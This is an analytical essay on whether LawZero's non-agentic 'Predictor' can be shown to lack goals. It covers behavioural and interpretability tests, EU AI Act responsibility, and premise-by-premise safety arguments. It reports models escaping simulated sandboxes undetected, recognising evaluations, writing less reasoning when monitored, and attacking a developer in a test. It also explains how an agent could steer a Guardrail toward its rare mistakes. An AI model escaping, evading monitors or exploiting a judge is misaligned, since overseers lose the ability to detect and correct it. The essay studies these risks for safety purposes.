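A test of a system can also include its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in the research behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes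 that needed the most complicated actions.

These figures come from a pre-release model with its safety protections turned off, and the researchers had told it to escape. They therefore show how well the monitor would handle an escape attempt, but provide little evidence of how often the model would try to escape without being told to.

### Every possible scaffold

The strongest claim about conversion is that no possible scaffold would make a given model an agent. One working agent would refute this claim, but failed attempts cannot prove it because there is always another scaffold to try. Even one scaffold with 20 on-off settings has more than a million versions, and trying each for a minute would take about two years. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the official scaffold and 38 per cent with OpenAI's memory settings, and a tester could not have predicted from those scores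 that it would reach 95 per cent with Schema.

The claim cannot be proved, and for an accurate Predictor it is almost certainly false. In the dam case, one line of code was enough to turn a predictor into an agent, and LawZero itself plans to build an agent on its Predictor.

A developer could more sensibly claim that a team with a certain kind of access, budget and amount of time couldn't build an agent above some level of ability. Testers can check this by paying people to try. If five independent teams each get the weights for a month and all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that a similar team would succeed less than 45 per cent of the time. That isn't very reassuring, and it would become less so as better coding tools made scaffolds easier to write. A success would be more informative than the failures, since it would show how much time and money the conversion took.

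### Looking for a goal in the weights

Testing can't easily establish that weights have no goals, because a goal might affect behaviour only in rare circumstances. Researchers can look for evidence in a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system with a goal can be recognised by its behaviour, because it reliably produces an outcome that behaviour without a goal would almost never produce. Suppose a city asks a Predictor to rate two equally good suppliers for each of 20 separate contracts, and gives each contract to the higher-rated one. If the same supplier wins all 20, chance is a poor explanation, because that would happen by chance only about once in 500,000 times.

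But the pattern could come from an ordinary bias, for instance because the winning supplier gets more coverage in the training data. To tell which it is, the city could tell the Predictor that it will now choose the supplier with the *lower* rating. A biased Predictor would keep rating the same supplier higher, while one that wanted that supplier to win, and believed the city, would rate it lower. This is a version of Kenton's test. It works only for outcomes that the testers thought to check, so a Predictor with a goal about something else would pass.

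Bengio and colleagues also list tests of whether the Predictor's statements mean what they appear to mean. Researchers could ask the same question in the factual form and as a question about what somebody said, translate it into other languages, or look for contradictions between related answers. An auditor could also read the Explainer's statements. If the network's reasoning involved an agent with a plan, some of that should appear there, but this check would miss any beliefs that the network never puts into words.

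Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might reveal those. Anthropic already uses it in audits. cheema describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge model scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly a given internal state influenced what the model did. A score of 6 or more means that the state is linked to a concrete choice. This is a better way to test for goals than any questionnaire, but somebody must first know which internal state to look for. Models may also notice some of this testing. LawZero's own experiment found that they can often detect when researchers disturb their activations, which is a common interpretability technique.

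The remaining kind of evidence is an argument from training, which developers of ordinary models also rely on. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case against severe hidden misalignment draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the particular training that the current models received, and an assessment of the finished models. Each line of evidence alone supports at most a judgement of "unlikely", but Anthropic judges such misalignment "very unlikely" when they are combined. How much the combination adds depends on whether the lines of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. For example, if both the earlier and the current models behaved well because they recognised tests, experience with the former and the assessment of the latter would share a weakness. Anthropic lists awareness of evaluation among the limitations.

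### What LawZero thinks testing can do

LawZero relies mainly on the argument from training and acknowledges that testing can confirm little. Bengio and colleagues write that consequence-invariant training is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", meaning from inputs and outputs alone. They describe their symmetry as a specification, not a practical test.

Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two villages gets a new clinic. A tester asks the Predictor how likely the clinic is to open on time if the northern village wins, and how likely if the southern one does. The Predictor answers 60 and 50 per cent. It may favour the north, or it may have made an ordinary mistake. Or the northern village may have better roads, in which case swapping the villages doesn't preserve the prior probabilities and the definition doesn't apply to the pair. To prove a violation, the tester has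 to produce a swap that leaves the prior unchanged.

Testing a Predictor also cannot settle whether the requirement is met, because the requirement applies to the training process and not to each Predictor it produces. A Predictor that fails the test may have come from sound training, and one that answers 50 per cent to everything would pass after any training. The developer's code and records are better evidence. An auditor could use them to check whether anything observed after release affected the training score or the choice of which version to keep. Bengio and colleagues believe a developer could write a training objective that has the symmetry by definition, though they leave to future work exactly how the formal symmetry relates to the informal ban on rewarding consequences.

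Bengio and colleagues propose trying to falsify assumptions about the theorem's two factors, the rarity of dangerous Predictors and how much more common training makes them. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by training score, and search for dangerous ones within each group, especially where training tends to end up. Finding many in one group would refute the assumption that they are rare there, but finding none would not confirm it, because such searches "cannot certify" claims of rarity "on their own". Certification would need a structural argument or carefully calibrated sampling, perhaps with methods physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy.

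They also suggest a way to check the enrichment factor. Training responds to certain measurable features of a network, such as its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the score. If those features predict which Predictors in a band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set, training could be drawn towards that set by accident.

Even a refutation would need more care than the proposal suggests, because the theorem depends on the *share* of Predictors that are dangerous. A search designed to find dangerous Predictors may find many of them even if that share is small, just as training by reward found winning strategies for Go despite their rarity. To estimate the share, researchers would have to sample Predictors without selecting for danger, or correct for that selection.

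Ordinary training runs avoid this difficulty, because the theorem is ultimately about them. In the earlier illustration, the two factors limited the chance of a dangerous Predictor to 1 in 20,000. If 2 of 100 independent runs produced one, the limit would almost certainly be wrong, because such a result would occur at most about once in 80,000 times if the limit were right. Confirming the limit with 95 per cent confidence would take about 60,000 runs without a dangerous Predictor, which nobody will do with a model that costs billions to train.

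Small models in artificial worlds are more promising to test. The definition of "dangerous" relies on the honest posterior. Nobody can compute this for the real world, but researchers could compute it exactly for a simple enough simulation. They would then have to argue that the results carry over to large Predictors.

### Models that suspect a test

All behavioural evidence is weaker if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in one. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

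A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or act on the possibility, but its good behaviour becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs without misconduct. If every run counts as evidence about real use, the rate of misconduct is at most about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of the runs, and those runs are therefore not evidence about real use, only 40 remain and the upper limit rises to about 7 per cent.

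Even those 40 may be suspect, since a model needn't write down everything it works out. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on this work, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

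Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real developer. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Failing a test can therefore be strong evidence against a model even if passing it would be only weak evidence in the model's favour.

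The important question is how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. cheema distinguishes awareness of evaluation from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. An invariant model's results would be valid even if it constantly suspected it was being tested.

Lacking memory would not by itself prevent a Predictor from recognising a test. The weights of Mythos 5.2 don't store anything between calls either, and the model still found signs of a test in its input. A single query can contain such signs, and LawZero's design lets the scaffold include a history of earlier queries when it queries the Predictor about harm. Recognising a test is also a prediction task, so a better Predictor should be better at it.

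Because the Predictor has no memory, it cannot distinguish a repeated query from the original. If the scaffold keeps exact copies of real queries, testers can run them again and get the answers the Predictor gives in real use. The same can be done with a single call to an ordinary language model, but an agent's task may involve hundreds of calls and responses from the outside world, which are much harder to reproduce. The method covers only queries that people have already asked, and testers still need to know the right answers.

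An honest Predictor should sometimes answer differently in a test. Suppose a Guardrail has to estimate the chance that somebody will be poisoned if the system releases a recipe for a toxin. If the query plainly comes from a safety tester, that chance is lower, because testers don't make the toxin. The Guardrail might then release the recipe to the tester and withhold it from the public, even though it has no goals. Testers can deal with this by stating in the query that the request comes from an unknown member of the public. An honest Predictor would answer on that assumption, but one with a hidden goal might ignore it, so the remedy works only if the Predictor is already honest.

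### Who would owe the promise in Europe

The EU's AI Act defines models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can become part of many different systems. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, for "explicit or implicit objectives". Neither definition depends on whether the model or system is an agent. A question-answering program that only returns probabilities would be an AI system, since the definition includes predictions among the outputs.

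The Predictor inside it would probably be a general-purpose model if it were large. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission uses a rule of thumb that covers models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations that can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A Predictor that returns only a number might seem to fall outside this. But its Explainer writes statements in ordinary language, and the rule is only a guide to the Act's broader test of generality. (The Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, so LawZero's prototypes wouldn't count.)

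If one company supplies a model and another builds it into a product for the European market, the supplier keeps the duties for the model and the builder takes on those for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A company that modifies another company's model may also become the provider of a new one. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the European Commission assumes it does if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects this to be exceptional, according to its *General FAQ*.

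The table applies these rules to a Predictor that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so that a third is 10^25.

| Change to the Predictor | Compute used | New model provider? | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another firm adds a scaffold that acts** | No training | No | The developer for the model, the firm for the system |
| **Another firm trains it by reward to pursue sales** | 10^23 | No | The firm for the system, but nobody clearly for the new goal in the weights |
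| **Another firm retrains it on medical records** | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | The firm, but only for its modification |
| **The developer trains it by reward to pursue sales** | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | The developer, for what counts as the same model |

The amount of compute used in a change is a poor guide to whether it adds a goal. The reward training in the second row uses a hundredth of the threshold, and Betley's team changed GPT-4o's behavior across many topics with 6,000 examples. The medical retraining might add no goal.

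In the last row, later training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A developer could promise that a Predictor has no goals, train it by reward the following year, and legally still be supplying the same model. A promise about weights should therefore name the version it covers.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to addressing agency. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and lists their capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. Capabilities include long-term planning and recognizing when an evaluation is under way, propensities include pursuing goals, resisting changes to them and seeking power, and affordances include access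 to tools. This is very close to LawZero's division into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, perhaps partly because Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. Developers who sign also agree to test models with scaffolds and tools like those people will use, so some of the evidence about a model comes from testing it as part of a system.

No rule requires anyone to promise that an AI is not an agent. If someone made that promise, the developer would naturally be responsible for it as it applies to the weights, because the Code treats propensities as a matter for the model's provider. The firm that built the product and the organisation using it would be responsible for the promise as it applies to the deployed system.

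For now, the developer's duties have more force, because those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. If a firm builds an agent for a high-risk use around a Predictor, the strictest rules on that product will therefore not apply until at least December 2027.

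Nobody is obviously responsible for the claim about conversion. Under the Code, developers should consider how they release a model, how easily somebody could steal it and how easily users could remove its guardrails. These all affect how hard conversion would be, but they concern the developer's precautions. A developer can do little to keep a promise about what a stranger builds by adding a scaffold to a copy of the weights.

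## Which claim each argument for Scientist AI needs

Nobody can guarantee much about what strangers would build from a copy of the Predictor, but several of the main arguments for building one don't depend on such a guarantee. To show which arguments do, we write each one as premises and a conclusion, and label each premise by whether it concerns the weights, the deployed system, conversion, or none of these ("background"). The premises are a reconstruction, not LawZero's wording.

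### It will not deceive its users

1. An AI system deceives or manipulates people only if slanted answers would serve a goal of the model or of whoever deploys it. **
2. The Predictor's weights have no goal that slanted answers would serve. *(weights)*
3. The scaffold doesn't choose or alter answers to influence the reader. *(system)*
4. So the system will not deceive or manipulate its users.

The argument needs the premise about the weights because people will mostly ask a Predictor questions whose answers they can't check. Bengio blames flattery in today's models on training on human approval, since text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. Nobody reading the skewed estimates for the 100 bridges would have noticed anything wrong.

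But the premise is weaker than the claim that the weights have no goals. By Kenton's definition, the Predictor and its training together are an agent whose goal is a good training score. The argument still holds because that goal gives the agent no reason to mislead a reader.

The premise about the scaffold can fail even if every prediction is honest. Suppose a burglar alarm company asks the Predictor for next year's chance of a burglary on each of a town's 40 streets. The average is 1 per cent and the highest is 6 per cent, but the company's website deceives visitors by showing all of them the 6 per cent as "burglary risk in your town". This condition is modest, though, because a company can meet it by showing people the answer to the question they asked.

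The conclusion is about deception, not error. LawZero excludes one-off honest mistakes from its safety case, but an honestly mistaken forecast that a bridge will hold can lead to as many deaths as a dishonest one.

### It can judge other AIs' actions

1. The Predictor doesn't shade its estimates of harm to let actions through. *(weights)*
2. It knows enough to recognise the harms that matter. *(weights, but about knowledge and not goals)*
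3. The AI under judgement can't exploit its mistakes. *(system)*
4. When it blocks an action, whatever happens instead is safe. *(system)*
5. So people can rely on it to judge other AIs' actions.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the Predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The first premise is essential because a judge with its own goals might approve a harmful action that served those goals.

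Bengio and colleagues (2025) write that when a rule is vague, the Guardrail would consider its plausible interpretations and reject an action that is too likely to violate any of them. Suppose a hospital's agent proposes to free beds by discharging 30 patients early, and the rule is not to harm patients. The risk is 0.1 per cent if "harm" means death, but 40 per cent if it includes an emergency readmission. With a limit of 5 per cent, the Guardrail blocks the plan, because the second interpretation is plausible.

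People still have to write the rule. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that a Scientist AI is not guaranteed to reach the truth about morality, so it is safer to ask it whether an action would injure anyone than whether the action would be wrong.

The premise about exploiting mistakes is the hardest to secure. One trick is to attach an impossible condition to a plan. The chance of harm given a condition X is

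P(harm | X) = P(harm and X) / P(X),

and if X can't happen, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer is as correct as any other. The 2025 paper's remedy is to reject queries whose conditions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

A subtler problem is that the 2026 paper's accuracy guarantee holds for a given mix of queries. The guarantee allows for rare queries on which the Predictor is confidently wrong, and an agent partly controls which queries the Guardrail receives. Suppose a Guardrail misjudges one in 100,000 of the queries that hospital staff send, and nearly all of these mistakes involve one obsolete unit of dosage. Staff might go for months without seeing a mistake. An agent that noticed the pattern could write all its plans in that unit, and the Guardrail would be wrong most of the time, even though its weights and its honesty had not changed.

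*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a more general limit. Any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe mislabels at least one agent. The proof constructs an agent that runs the labelling program on itself, then makes a dangerous request if the label is "safe" and a harmless one if the label is "unsafe".

An agent that can consult its judge and then change its action does not make AI judges useless. If a cautious judge labels this agent unsafe, its mistake is only a false alarm. A Guardrail also assesses one proposed action at a time, and a well-written scaffold prevents the agent from changing that action after the verdict. Operators still shouldn't let an agent consult its own judge freely before it acts.

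According to the 2026 paper, a Guardrail for an agent needs a conservative action to fall back on when it blocks one of the agent's actions. Refusing to send an email is usually safe, but it would be dangerous to refuse every steering command from an agent bringing a ferry into harbour.

So the argument needs non-agentic weights, but its other conditions are modest only if the AI being judged isn't trying to get past the Guardrail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) suggests that a Scientist AI could in principle guard any agent, "regardless of how it was built", which seems too optimistic. The 2025 paper calls such a Guardrail a valuable line of defence, but says that more research is needed on whether it could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. Stronger guarantees would probably require constraints on that agent's design. *AI Safety*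 describes a more plausible division of labour, in which the Predictor anticipates risks and the surrounding system adds independent verification and operational controls.

The argument also doesn't yet apply to the Guardrail that LawZero could build soonest. The 2025 paper's short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model, which learned by imitating people. Such a Guardrail may be useful, but LawZero couldn't point to non-agentic weights to show that it is honest.

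### It can help design later AIs

The 2025 paper warns that if researchers ask an untrusted agent to help them build a safe superintelligence, the agent might propose code with back doors they can't detect, and so get them to build something that serves its own goals.

1. A helper can slip its own aims into a design only if it has aims. **
2. The Predictor has no aims that a design could serve. *(weights)*
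3. The people and software that turn its answers into a design add no hidden aims either. *(system)*
4. So the Predictor can help design later AIs without anybody's hidden aims getting in.

This argument relies more than the others on non-agency in the weights, because the researchers want help with designs that they don't fully understand. An engineer can check a timetable assistant's answers against the timetable, but she has no similar reference for answers about a machine that nobody has built.

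The 2025 paper gives a reason to think hidden aims are unlikely. Its prior favours short theories, and each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability. Adding a hidden instruction that takes 10 bits to write therefore divides a theory's prior probability by 2^10, or 1,024, and a 30-bit instruction divides it by about a billion. But this penalty applies to theories in the exact posterior, which a trained network only approximates, so the case for the premise still depends on the safety theorem and its two unmeasured numbers.

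Whether the premise about people and software is modest depends on who writes the design. A Predictor estimates probabilities and doesn't write programs. Researchers could ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, or how likely a given training method is to produce a model that resists being switched off, and then write the code themselves. But if they have a coding agent write 200,000 lines and ask the Predictor how likely each file is to contain a back door, they are using the Predictor to judge another AI's actions, so they also need all the premises of the previous argument.

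Even if the argument succeeds, the later AI could still have goals, because it might acquire them in its own training without any designer putting them there.

### It is a safe part for an agent

1. The Predictor's forecasts are honest. *(weights)*
2. The agent's goals and limits are in code that people can read. *(system)*
3. An agent with honest forecasts and readable goals is safe. *(system)*
4. So the Predictor is a safe part from which to build an agent.

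The third premise is false as it stands. The saboteur's program at the dam had honest forecasts and a goal anyone could read, yet it worked to flood the town. We could repair the premise by requiring good goals, but they would have to stay good when a capable program searches hard for ways to satisfy them.

Bengio and colleagues remark that a specification of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need one for the Predictor, because training never optimises against their specification of harm, which affects only the Guardrail and the analysis. An agent that searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest estimated chance of success and safety does optimise against it.

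The same search also makes the Predictor's ordinary errors matter more. Suppose each of 1,000 plans really has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and the Predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a program picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 66 per cent on average, but the plan's real chance of being safe will still be 50 per cent. An approximation can produce this overestimate even if it has no goals. The exact posterior wouldn't, because plans that it rated at 66 per cent would be safe 66 per cent of the time, however the program chose among the ratings.

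This argument needs the claim about the weights, because reading the scaffold would not reveal a false forecast. It also needs a safety argument for the whole agent, which LawZero has listed as future work.

### It can be offered to the public, or its weights released

These are very different proposals. For a public service that the operator controls, the argument is:

1. The Predictor has no goals that its answers serve. *(weights)*
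2. The operator can stop users from obtaining dangerous answers, or from building a dangerous agent, through the interface. *(system, and conversion by people who can only submit queries)*
3. So it is safe to offer the Predictor to the public.

If the developer releases the weights, the second premise has to become:

2. Nobody who downloads the weights could readily obtain dangerous answers or build a dangerous agent with them. *(conversion)*

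LawZero doesn't claim this. The 2026 paper says the Predictor's designers don't intend to deploy it without a Guardrail, because doing so "could lead to misuse". The 2025 paper's examples of misuse include designing bioweapons and tailoring propaganda to swing an election. A person could do these things by asking a non-agentic AI questions and acting on the answers.

Non-agentic weights do little to stop someone from downloading a Predictor and misusing it, and greater accuracy can make the misuse worse. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right if the danger is a Predictor with hidden goals, but a more accurate Predictor is also a better tool for a person who wants to misuse it.

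Training weights to resist harmful fine-tuning wouldn't solve the problem either. It may stop someone from retraining a model, but adding a scaffold doesn't require changing the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, with restrictions where there are credible threats of misuse. A Predictor could belong in a restricted tier even if there were excellent evidence that it had no hidden goals. Narrow models would be better candidates for release. The 2025 paper suggests using a general Scientist AI to train smaller ones that know only one field. If someone built an agent around a Predictor of crop diseases, the agent would know only about crop diseases. This restriction on its intelligence would limit the harm it could do, whatever its builder wanted.

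### It lowers the world's total risk from AI agents

1. Hidden goals in powerful AIs make up much of the world's risk from AI agents. **
2. The Predictor has no hidden goals. *(weights)*
3. People would use it to replace riskier AIs or to restrain them. *(system)*
4. It wouldn't make dangerous agents much easier to build. *(conversion)*
5. So building it lowers the total risk.

Bengio and colleagues themselves gave a reason to doubt the fourth premise in 2025. They suggested that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, which could arise if, for example, hostile actors converted a non-agentic AI into an agent.

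However, the premise is only about the difference the Predictor would make. A criminal who can already download a capable agent has little reason to convert a Predictor. The Predictor would add the most risk if it were much more capable than any agent he could get. A Guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AIs it guards, so the Predictors most useful for defence are also the most worth stealing. The argument therefore needs either strict control of the weights or a claim about conversion.

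| Argument | About the weights | About the deployed system | About conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Won't deceive users** | No goal that slanted answers would serve | Answers not selected to influence readers | Nothing |
| **Can judge other AIs** | Unslanted estimates of harm, and enough knowledge | No way to exploit its mistakes, and a safe fallback | Nothing |
| **Can help design later AIs** | No aims that a design could serve | No hidden aims from the people or software writing the design | Nothing |
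| **Safe part for an agent** | Honest forecasts | A safety argument for the whole agent | Nothing |
| **Safe to offer to the public** | No goals that its answers serve | Access control and filters that work | Users can't convert it through the interface |
| **Safe to release the weights** | The same, but it helps little | Nothing the developer could enforce | Nobody can readily misuse or convert it |
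| **Lowers total risk** | No hidden goals | It replaces or restrains riskier AIs | It adds little to what people can already build |

The entries marked "nothing" assume that the weights stay with the operator. If someone steals the weights, the first four arguments still apply to the operator's system but not to the thief's.

### An invented risk sum

Some made-up figures show why the argument about total risk is so demanding. Suppose AI agents could cause a catastrophe in the next decade by three independent routes. The chance of a catastrophe from hidden goals in the weights is 1 per cent, from careless deployment 2 per cent, and from deliberate conversion 5 per cent. The chance of at least one is

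1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 7.8 per cent.

Now suppose that everybody switches to Predictors and the risk from hidden goals falls to 0.01 per cent. The total becomes

1 − 0.9999 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9 per cent.

Making one route a hundred times less likely has lowered the total risk by less than a percentage point. Halving the risk from conversion instead would have lowered the total to 5.4 per cent. If the new Predictors also raised the risk from conversion from 5 to 6 per cent, the total would be 7.9 per cent, slightly higher than at the start.

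The sum leaves out the Predictor's benefits as a Guardrail. If Guardrails also halved the risk from careless deployment, and conversion stayed at 5 per cent, the total would fall to 6.0 per cent.

The routes may not be independent either. A company in a hurry might both deploy its models carelessly and fail to protect its weights from thieves. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* raises the same question about whether safety methods fail separately or together. If the smaller risks arose only in cases where conversion would have caused a catastrophe anyway, the total would be 5 per cent, and removing hidden goals would not change it. If the routes never overlapped, removing hidden goals would lower the total from 8 to 7 per cent. So with these figures, the reduction is at most about one percentage point.

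### Why the routes may not deserve equal weight

The sum counts every catastrophe as equally bad. The 2025 paper insists on separating how likely a harm is from how severe it would be, because an unlikely event can be just as worrying if it is severe enough. Suppose that careless deployment would do 1 unit of harm, deliberate conversion 4 and hidden goals 50. The expected harm is then

0.01 × 50 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.72 units.

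Cutting the chance of the first to 0.01 per cent reduces this by 69 per cent, to 0.225 units, but lowers the total probability by only 12 per cent.

Hidden goals may be the worst route. An operator who deploys a system carelessly will often notice the trouble and can switch the system off. But an AI with a hidden goal has a reason to behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed, so people may get no warning. Bengio adds that larger models with more training are better at finding actions that achieve their goals. He expects misbehaviour to worsen as capabilities grow unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

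The reply depends on conversion being much less severe, which is disputable. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity could build an agent as destructive as one that arose by accident. If conversion also caused 50 units of harm, the expected harm would start at 3.02 units, and nearly eliminating hidden goals would reduce it by only 16 per cent.

Still, defenders would probably be better placed against a converted Predictor than against a model with a goal in its weights. The attacker's goal is in his own scaffold, so other copies of the weights remain honest, and defenders can use them to predict what his agent will do and to check their own plans. If the goal is in the weights, every copy has it, including the ones defenders rely on for advice.
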